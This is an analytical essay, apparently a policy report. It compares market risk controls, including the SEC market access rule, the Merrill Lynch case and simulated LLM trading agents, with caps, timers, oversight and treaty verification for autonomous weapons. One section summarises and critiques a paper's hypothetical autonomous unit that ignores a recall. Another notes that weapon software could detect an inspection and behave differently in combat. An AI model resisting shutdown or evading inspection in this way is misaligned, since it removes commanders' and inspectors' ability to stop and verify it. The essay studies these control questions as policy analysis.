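Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials verify that the weapon is designed to stop or seek operator input when it can't stay within its constraints. The list for the second review omits that item but requires a way to monitor for changes that could cause failures. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews. The general policy on constraints would still apply, but no senior official would have verified that the weapon complied with it.

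Some defensive systems don't need these reviews, including those that protect crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks. To be exempt, these systems must fire only at equipment, and an operator must supervise them and be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The exemption is understandable, since militaries have long experience with such defences, but these are also the most dangerous weapons to switch off at the wrong moment.

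The directive addresses that danger indirectly. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It excludes reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing, so a weapon that is always off would not satisfy the policy. The directive does not cover cyber operations, where a cap on actions would have the most effect.

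These rules may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A new version would probably keep some requirement to stop, since the memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable". AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems to respect the chain of command.

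Whichever version applies will soon cover more drones. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

### When the connection drops

Cancel on disconnect works because the order is held at the exchange, where a working computer can detect that the customer's connection has dropped and remove the order. A drone that loses contact has nobody at its end of the link, so it has to detect the loss and respond by itself. Its programmed response, called lost-link behaviour, might be to return to base, circle until contact resumes, attack only a target that an operator has already approved, or go on choosing targets.

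Directive 3000.09 has no explicit rule for a lost link, although it lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Its other provisions imply that a weapon outside its permitted area must end the engagement if it can't reach an operator for input. But the directive doesn't require an approved autonomous drone to stop if it loses contact 20 minutes into a one-hour authorization and is still inside its area.

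Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. If it could select new ones after losing its communications link, the directive would treat it as autonomous, and it would normally need the senior reviews. The exemption for defensive systems is a harder case because it includes networked defence, where the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. The operator can then intervene only over a link that an enemy can jam.

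Exchanges can afford to react to a short silence, because connections seldom fail and a cancelled order usually costs little. On a battlefield with constant jamming, the same setting would send most drones home. Suppose that a drone's outages last a minute on average, and that each is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. The share of outages that outlast a waiting time W is then:

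Share = e^(−W / average outage)

If heartbeats came every second and the drone ended its mission after missing two, the number Cboe uses, 97% of outages would end the mission. If the drone waited 5 minutes, fewer than 1% would. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers more than 8 kilometres in 5 minutes, and nobody can call it back during that time.

A timer does repair the launch limit N ≤ B + rT, which fails if jamming blocks the order to stop. Suppose that the launcher needs a fresh signal from a person to continue, and that it stops by itself when a time W has passed since the last one. People who notice a fault simply stop sending the signal, and the enemy can't help the faulty launcher by blocking a message that nobody needs to send. The bound becomes:

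N ≤ B + r(T + W)

The earlier launcher has a burst of 4, a refill of one launch every 5 minutes and a 10-minute response time. A 5-minute timer limits it to 4 + (10 + 5)/5 = 7 launches, however long the jamming lasts. The launcher's computer must not count ordinary radio contact as permission, because an automatic heartbeat signal could then keep resetting the timer and let the launcher continue for hours while no person was paying attention.

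The timer is a problem for defence, because a battery that stopped firing after 5 minutes of jamming would be useless when it was needed. An enemy could jam it deliberately to make it stop. One compromise is to exempt launches against incoming missiles from the timer, though the software might still mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

### Whether a weapon might resist being stopped

Jamming, distance and bad design can all make a weapon hard to stop. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, add the "stop button problem", arguing that an AI system may resist a shutdown command if it treats the command as interference with its mission. In their example, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a crisis has eased, but the unit ignores the recall because its objective is to "defend at all costs".

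The reasoning applies to software that chooses whatever plan earns the highest score. Suppose it gets 100 points for holding a bridge until morning and none for obeying a recall. It then scores higher by ignoring the recall. If the designers award 150 points for obeying, the software scores highest by provoking a recall. If they award exactly 100, both choices score the same, and the software gains nothing by keeping its radio working so that a recall can reach it. *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015), the theoretical paper that Colijn and Podar cite, examines such problems.

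They offer little evidence that weapons would resist a stop command. The unit that ignores its recall is hypothetical, the paper they cite is theoretical, and they report no test in which a weapon or any other machine resisted such a command. In their summary table they present resistance as something that happens, but in the text they describe it as a possibility under specific conditions. This is enough to show that designers should test for resistance, but not how likely it is.

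The argument also assumes that the software choosing the plan controls whether the stop takes effect, which need not be true in a simple weapon. If a separate circuit cuts power to the launch mechanism, the stop works however the targeting software scores a recall. The same is true of a launcher that locks after four launches until a person renews its allowance. The danger is greater if one program plans the mission, handles the radio and controls the weapon, because a fault or a badly chosen goal could then affect all three.

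Separate hardware works less well for a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, because it has no launcher to lock. A separate circuit could disarm the warhead, but the software would still be flying the drone, which could kill somebody when it hit the ground even without an explosion.

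## Who sets the limits and who may change them

Even if software can't override a limit, the people who use the software may be able to raise it. A trader with a half-finished order or a commander in the middle of an attack has a reason to want a higher limit. American securities law therefore puts the broker, not the customer, in charge of the limits on the customer's orders.

### Why a customer may not hold the controls

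Paragraph (d) of the market access rule puts the required checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC explained in 2010 that the broker's staff must be able to monitor the controls in real time, and that only the broker's staff may adjust them. A fund that reaches its credit limit and wants another $5 million has to ask its broker to raise the limit. According to the SEC's staff, this also applies to a customer in the same corporate group as the broker.

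The SEC wrote that a customer that set its own limits would be "policing itself", while the broker carried the immediate financial risk of every order. For example, a fund that had lost nearly all the money it deposited would want a higher limit so that it could try to win the money back with one more large trade. The broker should lower the limit at that point, because it may have to cover the loss if the trade fails.

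The SEC applied the same reasoning to the software, so a broker can't rely on risk controls that the customer or its affiliates designed, built or maintained. Some commenters on the proposal objected that customers' technology could be just as good. Another warned that the delay from an independent system "could destroy the business model" of some arrangements with brokers and options traders. The SEC accepted that some customers had sophisticated systems but kept the ban. This seems right, because a customer that builds the controls can leave a gap in them, on purpose or by accident, even if it later hands them over.

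The broker can tighten or loosen its limits, while customers can only add stricter ones of their own.

The broker can use software that an exchange or an independent company builds, maintains and runs on its own premises. The provider can change a setting if the broker directs that particular change. The SEC judges independence by substance, so a software company that depends on the customer for much of its business might not qualify as independent even if the customer owns none of it. The controls can also be on the customer's premises, but the SEC's staff say the broker must then rigorously assess and monitor their security.

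One narrow exception lets a broker assign some legal checks to another broker that knows the customer better. Suppose broker A gives market access to broker B, which trades for a pension fund. A might see only B's combined orders, while B knows the fund and what it is allowed to buy. A can assign B, by written contract, legal checks that depend on this knowledge, such as blocking securities the fund may not trade. A must investigate B first, keep reviewing its work, and accept ultimate responsibility if B fails. B's assurance that it has good controls isn't enough. A can never hand over the financial limits, and the staff add that B can't hold even the legal checks when it trades for itself.

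The New York Stock Exchange argued on practical grounds that responsibility should stay with one party, because an exchange must be able to hold a specific party responsible for each order. It can't do this easily if it first has to work out which firm in a chain was in charge of which check.

### What brokers get wrong

Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply. Some commenters wanted the chief risk officer or an outside firm to certify instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive, partly to make senior managers talk to the staff who run the controls. The SEC's staff later said that a broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold, how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the threshold is still suitable. A broker may raise a threshold that has blocked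 orders, but it must record why.

Many brokers seem to find this hard. FINRA's 2025 list of faults includes limits too high for the firm's business, and firms that couldn't document why their limits were reasonable. Some firms raised limits during the day without requiring approval or recording a reason, or had no procedure to make sure temporary increases ended. If a broker raises a customer's limit from $10 million to $50 million for one busy Friday and nobody resets it, a faulty algorithm on Monday can do five times as much damage. Some firms' records of their annual review didn't list the systems and thresholds reviewed, so a chief executive who relied on those records to certify the controls would have little idea what had been checked.

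Other firms relied on an outside company's tools without understanding how they worked, perhaps partly because of cost. In 2010 the SEC estimated that a broker could buy controls for two connections to each of two trading venues for $96,000 a year. One commenter expected maintenance by outside vendors to cost more than $1 million.

FINRA's 2026 list is nearly the same as its 2025 list. In 2025 FINRA criticised firms for letting alternative trading systems (trading venues that aren't exchanges) set the firms' financial thresholds for bonds and similar securities. The 2026 list also covers exchanges and is no longer limited to those securities. Firms were still making basic mistakes about 15 years after the SEC adopted the rule, but FINRA doesn't say how many firms had each fault, so the lists can't show whether the problems are common or becoming more common.

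### Merrill Lynch's five-million-share limit

Merrill Lynch, a large American broker, had the required checks but set them so loosely that they had little effect. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal about 63 days of trading. Limits for some other trading strategies were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut them to 50,000 after the investigation began.

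Merrill's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one case, they caused Google's shares to fall by nearly 3% in less than a second. In two others, shares in Anadarko Petroleum and the software company Qualys fell 99%. Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a law blog's summary of the case, explains why the limits were so high. The senior managers of the business units had chosen many of them. Those managers were responsible for the trading that the limits could interrupt, so their position was much like that of a customer policing itself. The firm reviewed its controls periodically and concluded that they were working as expected. The reviewers confirmed that an order above 5 million shares would be refused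 but didn't ask whether 5 million was a sensible limit. The SEC also found that Merrill had violated the chief executive certification requirement in both 2013 and 2014.

A lower limit also had to apply at the right point. A limit of 50,000 shares would have stopped the Qualys order, which was for 381,020 shares and went out through the wrong algorithm. But in September 2012 a customer asked Merrill to buy or sell 200,000 shares of Tyco over a day, and a trader accidentally sent the whole order for immediate execution. The price rose 4% in under two seconds. A limit of 50,000 shares on orders arriving from customers would have refused this legitimate order. The same limit on orders leaving for the exchange would have let the algorithm trade in small pieces and stopped only the mistake.

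### Four hundred trading agents

A limit can be tight enough to block good orders or loose enough to miss faulty ones. Few brokers publish how often each happens, but a simulation can measure both. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested trading agents driven by language models. They first asked three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) what they would do with 300 shares they held in various situations. When shown an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares.

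They then simulated an hour of trading in one stock with a constant value of $100. Other simulated traders bought when the price fell below $100. Each agent held 300 shares, made a decision every four minutes, and bought or sold as often as its model had in the same situation.

Ten minutes into the hour, the researchers introduced one of three shocks: the fake headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with no attacker involved, or a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. The larger sale by itself caused a crash about as deep as the one in 2010.

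They also tested three controls, all outside the language models:

- A price freeze stops new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The threshold is three standard deviations, or three times the typical size of a one-minute movement in a calm market.
- Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. They use the broker's prices, whatever the agent has read.
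- A source check prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

The table gives the deepest price fall, averaged over 50 runs, for 400 agents using DeepSeek.

| Controls | Fake headline | Ten-minute sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Price freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
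| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Price freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check works perfectly against the headline but has no effect on the other two shocks, because in those the agents react to prices. The hard limits are weaker against the headline because the agents sell before any of them has lost money. Among the other models, Gemini's agents made the crash only slightly deeper, at 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect on it because they didn't trade on price changes alone. With 800 DeepSeek agents and no controls, the fall reached 23.7%.

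The hard limit was much safer when it stopped an agent from trading than when it sold the agent's shares. Wang and Saxena also tried a limit that sold the shares once the agent had lost 3%. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price then fell by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limits.

When DeepSeek's agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the crash deepened to 35.9%, but it stayed at 9.2% with the freeze and the hard limits. The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, which fell along with the price as the sales arrived.

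These results come from a simulated market, and some of its assumptions favour a crash. With 400 agents on four-minute cycles, the headline caused a fall of at least 5% in every run, but in only 13% of runs when each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes. The agents also mostly followed probabilities measured in advance, although a smaller test with live answers from Luna gave the same crash rates. Other assumptions may make recovery easier than in practice, since the stock has a known value and there is always a buyer below it. The results are good evidence that a limit can work without taking account of why an agent is selling, but the percentages aren't forecasts for a real exchange.

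### The price of a false halt

In an hour with no shock, the freeze stopped the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, because their ordinary trades sometimes moved the price enough to trigger it. Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five cut this to 0.2. The Gemini agents traded more and had 2.4 false halts an hour, or 1.5 at the higher threshold. At ten minutes each, 2.4 halts would freeze trading for 24 minutes of every hour.

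The looser threshold gave up little protection. Together with the hard limits, it kept every price fall within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents, compared with about 1 point at the tighter setting. For DeepSeek's agents, that looks like a good bargain. A broker can't assume that real faults will be so forgiving, so it has to weigh the two costs:

Cost per hour = F × c + q × M × L

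Here F is the number of false halts an hour, c is the loss from each one, q is the number of faults an hour, M is the share of faults that the limit misses, and L is the loss from each missed fault. A looser limit lowers F and raises M.

Suppose that loosening a limit cuts false halts from 0.6 to 0.2 an hour and that each false halt costs $1,000. The firm saves $400 an hour. Suppose also that a fault occurs once in 2,000 hours, that the looser limit misses one more fault in ten, and that each missed fault costs $10 million. The added cost is 0.1 × $10 million / 2,000, or $500 an hour. This exceeds the saving, so the firm should keep the tighter limit.

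The people on the trading desk would probably disagree, because they would notice fewer interruptions on the first day, while the extra missed fault would come about once in 20,000 hours of trading, or roughly 12 years. Many of them would have left by then. This may help explain why limits rise gradually even in well-run firms, and why somebody other than the desk should set them.

Wrongly halting a ship's missile defences would do far more harm than wrongly halting drones sent to attack parked trucks, so the two systems need different thresholds.

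### Who plays the broker in an army

Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a cap on the number of engagements, so an army that wanted one would have to decide who could raise it. In the market analogy, the unit that gains from the next strike and the software that plans it would be the customer. Whoever could raise the cap would be the broker, and would have to be outside both.

The unit's commander is a poor choice, because one who is losing a battle will want more strikes. The headquarters above is better placed but will be judged by the same battle's outcome, much as Merrill's managers depended on the trading they were supposed to limit. A separate office of safety or legal staff would have less to gain from the next strike, but it would also know less about the fighting and take longer to answer.

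These roles can be split. In a hypothetical arrangement, the separate office sets a ceiling of 12 engagements an hour for a group of drones. Headquarters sets the actual limit anywhere up to 12, normally at 4. The unit can lower the limit without asking, as a broker's customer can, but can't raise it. Headquarters can raise the limit within minutes to respond to a real attack, but nobody involved in the battle can remove it altogether.

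The exception for legal checks also has a useful military version. A unit on the ground may know that refugees started using a road this morning. It should be able to add that road to the list of places its drones may not attack, because the change draws on local knowledge and only makes the limits stricter. Someone outside the unit should still set the limit on the total number of strikes.

Jamming can cut the link to a remote counter, so the counter has to travel with the weapon. This makes exclusive control harder because the unit's technicians then have access to the counter, just as a customer's staff have access to a broker's controls installed on the customer's premises. The counter could be built to accept a higher limit only with a digital signature from headquarters, and inspectors could check it regularly for tampering. The company that makes the planning software should preferably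 not write the counter's software as well, because one misunderstanding about what counts as an engagement could then end up in both.

The person who approves an increase, like any second check, needs a different source of information from the planning software. If the enemy plants a false report of an armoured column, an officer who reads the same report as the software will probably agree to its request for more engagements. Wang and Saxena found that when half of 400 agents wrongly received confirmation of the fake headline, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

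A broker that gives a customer too much credit may have to cover the losses, so it has its own reason to be careful. The military has no equivalent, because an officer who approves too many strikes loses nothing automatically when one of them hits an ambulance. The incentive would have to come from dismissal or prosecution, which both depend on somebody finding out.

### Raising a limit in wartime

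An army at war will sometimes have good reasons to raise its limits, because officers set them in peacetime partly by guesswork and an enemy attack may be much larger than they expected. If nobody could raise a cap, commanders would probably abandon it in the first serious battle.

The danger is that increases compound. Suppose a unit's limit is 4 engagements an hour, headquarters raises it by half every week, and each new figure becomes the normal limit. After eight weeks the limit is above 100, although headquarters never approved an increase of more than half. If each increase expires after 24 hours and the limit returns to 4, the same weekly increases never take it above 6.

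Automatic expiry is better than requiring officers to reset the limit, since the faults FINRA lists show how easily people forget, even in calm offices. But the increase could expire in the middle of an attack. The software should warn officers an hour ahead so they can renew it, and an expiry shouldn't cancel launches that somebody has already approved. If jamming cuts contact with headquarters, the limit should still fall on time, except perhaps for missile defence.

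Officers could avoid the expiry by renewing the temporary increase every day. A third renewal in a row could therefore require approval from a more senior officer, who would have to decide whether the normal limit was wrong. If it was, further renewals would disguise a permanent change as a temporary one, so the limit should instead be changed permanently through the separate office, with the evidence in writing.

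### Logs and auditors

Neither expiry nor separate approval is much use if nobody can later find out what happened. A log should record every refusal and every change to a limit. An invented one for a single night might contain these entries:

| Time | Event | Decided by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Fifth engagement refused | Counter | Limit of 4 reached |
| 02:14 | Limit raised to 8 until 06:00 | Duty officer at headquarters | Second drone confirms six armoured vehicles |
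| 03:30 | Limit lowered to 5 | Unit commander | Refugees reported on the road |
| 06:00 | Limit returned to 4 | Counter | Increase expired |

The unit shouldn't be able to edit the log, and the weapon should send a copy elsewhere whenever it has a connection. Somebody outside the battle should then read the reasons. FINRA similarly recommends that a separate supervisor review the explanations staff gave for releasing orders from soft blocks. If the second drone had only repeated the first one's identification, for example, a reviewer might conclude that the officer had no real confirmation.

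A review should also check whether the limit could ever stop anything, a question Merrill's reviewers missed. A cap higher than the number of missiles on board would pass a test of its counter but never block a launch. A log with no refusals might mean that the software made no mistakes or that the limit was too loose to stop them. Inspectors could test the limit by feeding false targets into the planning software during an exercise and counting how many simulated launches it allowed.

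Auditors would need to inspect the software installed on the weapon. Wang and Saxena compared published designs for trading agents with their released code, and found that QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk-monitoring agent and the loss limit that its paper describes. None of the seven releases they examined enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. These were research prototypes that couldn't place real orders, so nobody lost money. An auditor who read only a weapon's manual could wrongly conclude that a live system has limits it lacks.

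Choosing the auditor is harder. Inspectors within the military have the necessary access and technical knowledge, but they ultimately answer to the same leaders as the people they inspect. A legislature's auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, are more independent, but secrecy can keep records from them, and they can't fine an army as the SEC fined Merrill. They can publish their findings, and legislators can refuse to fund a weapon if the auditors aren't allowed to check its limits.

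A senior officer could also certify the limits each year, as a broker's chief executive does. This would make it harder to blame a technician after a disaster. But the certification would mean little unless the auditors could see the evidence behind it and somebody could punish a false one.

Merrill's failures were also much easier to detect than a military's would be. Anyone following the market could see that Qualys's share price had fallen 99% in two seconds. When a drone mistakenly strikes an ambulance, the best records may belong to the force that fired, which may have logged the ambulance as an armoured vehicle. Auditors would need to compare the log with records the military doesn't control, such as hospital admissions, satellite images and witness accounts.

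## Markets have one gate and one rule-maker, and war has neither

A separate office can control a military unit's limits, and auditors can inspect them, but neither has any authority over the enemy. A trading firm's competitors, by contrast, send their orders to the same exchanges as the firm and are subject to the same law.

### Why market limits bind

An order has no effect until an exchange accepts it, so a firm can't trade on an exchange without going through its throttle. The exchange doesn't have to trust the firm or read its code, because it can count the messages that arrive and refuse the excess. A missile can destroy its target without passing through a gateway that counts launches and can block them.

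The exchange also knows whom to hold responsible. In proposing the market access rule, the SEC (2010) pointed out that only brokers and dealers could be members of an exchange. Everyone else has to trade under a member's identifier, so when something goes wrong, the regulator can identify the member and fine it.

Seeing the orders isn't enough if nobody acts on them. The SEC's proposal described Southwest Securities, which announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss in September 2009 after a smaller broker trading through it went far over its credit limits. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest didn't respond in time, and the trading went on until the end of the day. A gate also can't stop a mistake it isn't set up to check for. In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for one yen each.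 The order traded, and the exchange's rules didn't allow anyone to cancel it.

"One gate" is a simplification for American shares, which trade on many exchanges and other venues, each with its own gateway. Those gateways work as one because they share a rule-maker. Before 2010, the guidance from the New York Stock Exchange and the brokers' own regulator was mostly advisory. Nasdaq had a stricter new rule, but it covered only orders sent to Nasdaq, so a customer who found the checks too slow could trade elsewhere. The SEC wanted a single standard partly to reduce such switching.

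### The reward for dropping a check

The SEC noted in its proposal that electronic access helped brokers compete for more orders. Brokers had an incentive to drop their checks, since a customer racing other traders will prefer a broker that doesn't check, but the SEC didn't say outright that they did so to win business.

Suppose two brokers each earn $10 million a year from fast traders. If only one drops its checks, it takes $4 million of the other's business. A broker without checks also loses an average of $1 million a year to faulty orders. The table gives each broker's hypothetical yearly earnings.

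| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | A $10 million, B $10 million | A $6 million, B $13 million |
| A drops its checks | A $13 million, B $6 million | A $9 million, B $9 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 million more by dropping its checks, and the same is true for B. If both drop their checks, neither has a speed advantage, and each earns $1 million less than if both had kept them.

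A rule with a penalty changes the calculation. Let g be the business a broker gains by dropping its checks, h the expected losses from faulty orders, s the chance that the regulator catches it, and F the fine. The broker profits from dropping its checks only if:

g > h + s × F

In the example, s × F must exceed $3 million. If the regulator is certain to catch the broker, a fine slightly above that is enough, but if it catches only one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $30 million. The exchange's gateway raises s, because orders that skip the broker's system arrive by a different route. The regulator imposes F. Even in markets, s is well below one for subtler faults. Merrill Lynch's loose limits, for example, disrupted trading repeatedly before the SEC fined the firm.

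A common rule also protects brokers who already wanted to keep their checks, because they no longer lose customers by doing so. This protection may explain the proposal's wide support, but no regulator can offer it to a cautious army.

### A treaty for a battlefield circuit breaker

The article on flash wars from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law contains the most detailed plan for creating the central authority that war lacks. It was written by Kyle Brown, who commands a US Army battalion; Julian Gould, a mathematician who used to work in finance; and Jesse Hamilton, an Oxford lecturer and former bond trader.

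They would first define an "escalation metric", a number that rises as a conflict grows. It could combine the increase in combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts, and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would then require every country to equip all its military AI, including software that only advises commanders, with a circuit breaker based on this number. If the number rose too fast, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action by every autonomous weapon on all sides. Surveillance and reconnaissance would continue, so commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

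Brown, Gould and Hamilton admit that the lack of central control in combat makes traditional circuit breakers "impractical and ineffective." Their treaty would instead put a breaker inside each weapon.

That solves only half of the problem, because the weapons would still need to agree on the number. An exchange halts trading based on a price that it produces itself and that everyone sees, whereas two armies would each have their own estimate. If the breaker trips at 100, and country A's sensors give 80 while country B's give 120, B's weapons would stop and A's would carry on. The two countries could pool their data, but each would then reveal how much it can see, and either could send false figures.

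The suggested measures are also too slow. The number of combatants and fronts usually grows over days or weeks, while two automated cyber defences could attack each other for ten minutes without adding any soldiers. A limit on attacks per minute would react in time, but a government's deliberate offensive would also trigger it. Governments would then have to let a machine interrupt wars they meant to fight, and few are likely to agree to that.

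The paper concedes that a breaker could favour an aggressor who achieves its aims without triggering it. It calls for a metric that accounts for subtler aggression and rules that let defenders respond in proportion, and it accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats in exchange for a lower risk of a wider war. That trade-off could be worthwhile in a border skirmish, but a government about to lose its capital would surely switch the breaker off.

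The paper cites as a precedent the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects countries under the treaty banning those weapons. But its inspectors can take samples and measure stockpiles, and because the treaty bans the weapons entirely, any undeclared stock is a violation. A breaker treaty would permit the weapons but require particular software inside them, which is much harder to inspect. The paper also makes a more modest proposal, that the Pentagon's AI office simulate escalation and test breakers against it. This seems worth doing even if no treaty follows, since it would at least show whether any metric could trigger a breaker in time without also halting ordinary operations.

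### Which controls survive without a centre

The market controls that a firm applies to itself carry over to war much better than the ones an exchange applies to everybody.

| Control | Who applies it in markets | What a military can do without the enemy's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle on a firm's own program | The firm | Limit how fast its own weapons act |
| Pre-trade check | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Check its own targets |
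| Cumulative limit | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Limit its own total, but not both sides' combined total |
| Kill switch | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Stop its own weapons only |
| Throttle on every participant | The exchange | Nothing |
| Circuit breaker | The exchange or regulator | Nothing |
| Cancelling mistaken trades | The exchange | Nothing |
| Fines | The regulator | Punish its own people |

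A military is a fairly good central authority over its own forces. It issues the weapons, runs the networks, and can dismiss or prosecute officers. In one respect it has more power than a broker, because a broker's customers can move to a competitor with looser checks, while a drone unit can't avoid its cap by getting missiles from another army.

Allies are an intermediate case. In 2003, the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado had not loaded one of the sets of codes for recognising friendly aircraft. A coalition could make loading the codes a condition of joining its air defences, much as an exchange sets conditions for connecting to its gateway. An ally that refused would lose access to the shared radar picture, but a coalition has no such leverage over an enemy.

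### Alone, in pairs or by treaty

A military that caps its weapons unilaterally doesn't need anyone's consent or have to prove that it complies, but it alone bears the loss of any advantage it gives up.

Two rivals could instead adopt reciprocal caps, each keeping its limit for as long as the other does. No court or inspector enforces the arrangement, so it depends on each side's fear of losing the other's restraint. Imagine a long standoff on a border. Let b be what a country gains each week from having both caps in place instead of neither, and g the extra advantage it gets each week by secretly breaking its own cap while the other side keeps to its limit. Let p be the chance that the standoff lasts another week, and k the number of weeks the other side takes to notice and drop its cap for good. Cheating doesn't pay if:

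g ≤ b × pᵏ / (1 − pᵏ)

If p is 90% and the other side notices within a week, cheating is worthwhile only if g is more than 9 times b. If noticing takes seven weeks, the threshold falls to about 0.9 times b. A shorter expected conflict also makes cheating more attractive. With detection after one week but only a 50% chance that the conflict lasts another week, cheating is worthwhile if g exceeds b. Reciprocal caps therefore suit rivals who expect to face each other for years and can see what the other is doing. They would probably collapse in a war that either side expected to win within days.

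A treaty would apply one rule to many countries and could, in principle, do for armies what the SEC's rule did for brokers. But the inequality for brokers applies here too, so somebody has to detect violations and punish them. Other countries can respond with sanctions or by dropping their own caps, but both responses are uncertain, and a government fighting for its survival may not care about either.

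### Why a software cap is hard to verify

A drone limited to 4 engagements looks exactly like one limited to 400. Satellites can count missile silos, and inspectors can measure a rocket's range, but the drone's cap may be a single number in a file. An army could change that number in seconds and send the new one to a thousand drones at once.

Inspecting a sample of weapons works reasonably well when violations are hard to hide. If a country has 300 drones, 30 of them lack the cap, and inspectors choose 10 at random, they have about a 66% chance of finding at least one that lacks it. But if the cap is software, the country could install it on those 30 the night before the inspection and remove it afterwards, so the inspectors would find no violations.

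A demonstration has similar limits. If a drone stops after 4 simulated engagements, the inspectors know only that it stopped that day under those conditions. The software could detect a test and behave differently in combat. The inspectors would learn more from reading the code, but they would also learn how the weapon finds its targets and therefore how to fool it. No military will want to show that to a rival.

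A cryptographic hash is a partial solution. It is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Both countries could agree on the hash of an approved version of the software, and inspectors could check whether the version on the drone matches. But they would need to be sure that the drone was running the file they checked, and that nobody would replace it after they left.

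Separate hardware is more promising. The device described earlier, which releases four weapons and then locks, could be simple enough for inspectors to examine without seeing any targeting code. They could then fit it with a tamper-evident seal. The owner could still break the seals when a war began, but this would be slower and easier to notice. If each device took an hour to alter, 300 launchers would need 300 hours of technicians' work. The inspectors would also have to know about all the launchers, since an army could keep another 300 in a warehouse.

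A rate cap would do the most good for cyber weapons, but it would also be the hardest to verify because they have no launcher to seal and are easy to copy. The victim of cyber attacks can count the ones it notices, much as an exchange counts the messages it receives. But unlike an exchange, which knows which member is behind each connection, the victim may not know who attacked it.

### A limit on engagements in the UN draft

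Governments have nearly written an action cap into an international text. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain weapons. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

Under Box III, paragraph 7B of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, states should ensure that the people responsible for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) can anticipate and control the weapons' effects. One way is to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area, and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". This goes further than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which lists time and area but not the number of engagements. But the draft sets no figure,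 and the group had agreed to the wording only provisionally.

The limit on the number of engagements was still in the list in the summer of 2026, by then paragraph 36 of a draft final report. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the limit. But the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had proposed new wording without it, and several delegations objected.

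The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that week's meetings, records their arguments. Nigeria called the limit a concrete and important safeguard. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, said it gave useful guidance on what "scale of operation" meant. Norway accepted that the broader term already covered the limit but still wanted it back. Its delegate said that limiting engagements before "some kind of reauthorization is required" was a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with its commander's intent.

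Other delegations worried about any wording that implied constant supervision. Singapore said that a person couldn't meaningfully intervene in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. This is a good objection to having someone watch every launch, but it doesn't rule out a limit set beforehand, if the limit is high enough to allow defence against a real attack. Israel argued that people can exercise judgment through a system's design, operating parameters and mission planning, a description that fits an action cap fairly well. But Israel considers the existing law of war sufficient, so it wanted the whole list to be optional examples, or for items to be deleted or heavily qualified.

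It is unclear whether the reference to the number of engagements survived in the final report, which the UN's disarmament office lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said when he presented a revised draft on 3 September that the paragraph on control measures was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report. That report called for limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and scale, but not on the number of engagements. This makes it somewhat more likely that the reference was dropped, although the delegations that wanted it restored still had a day and a half to press for it.

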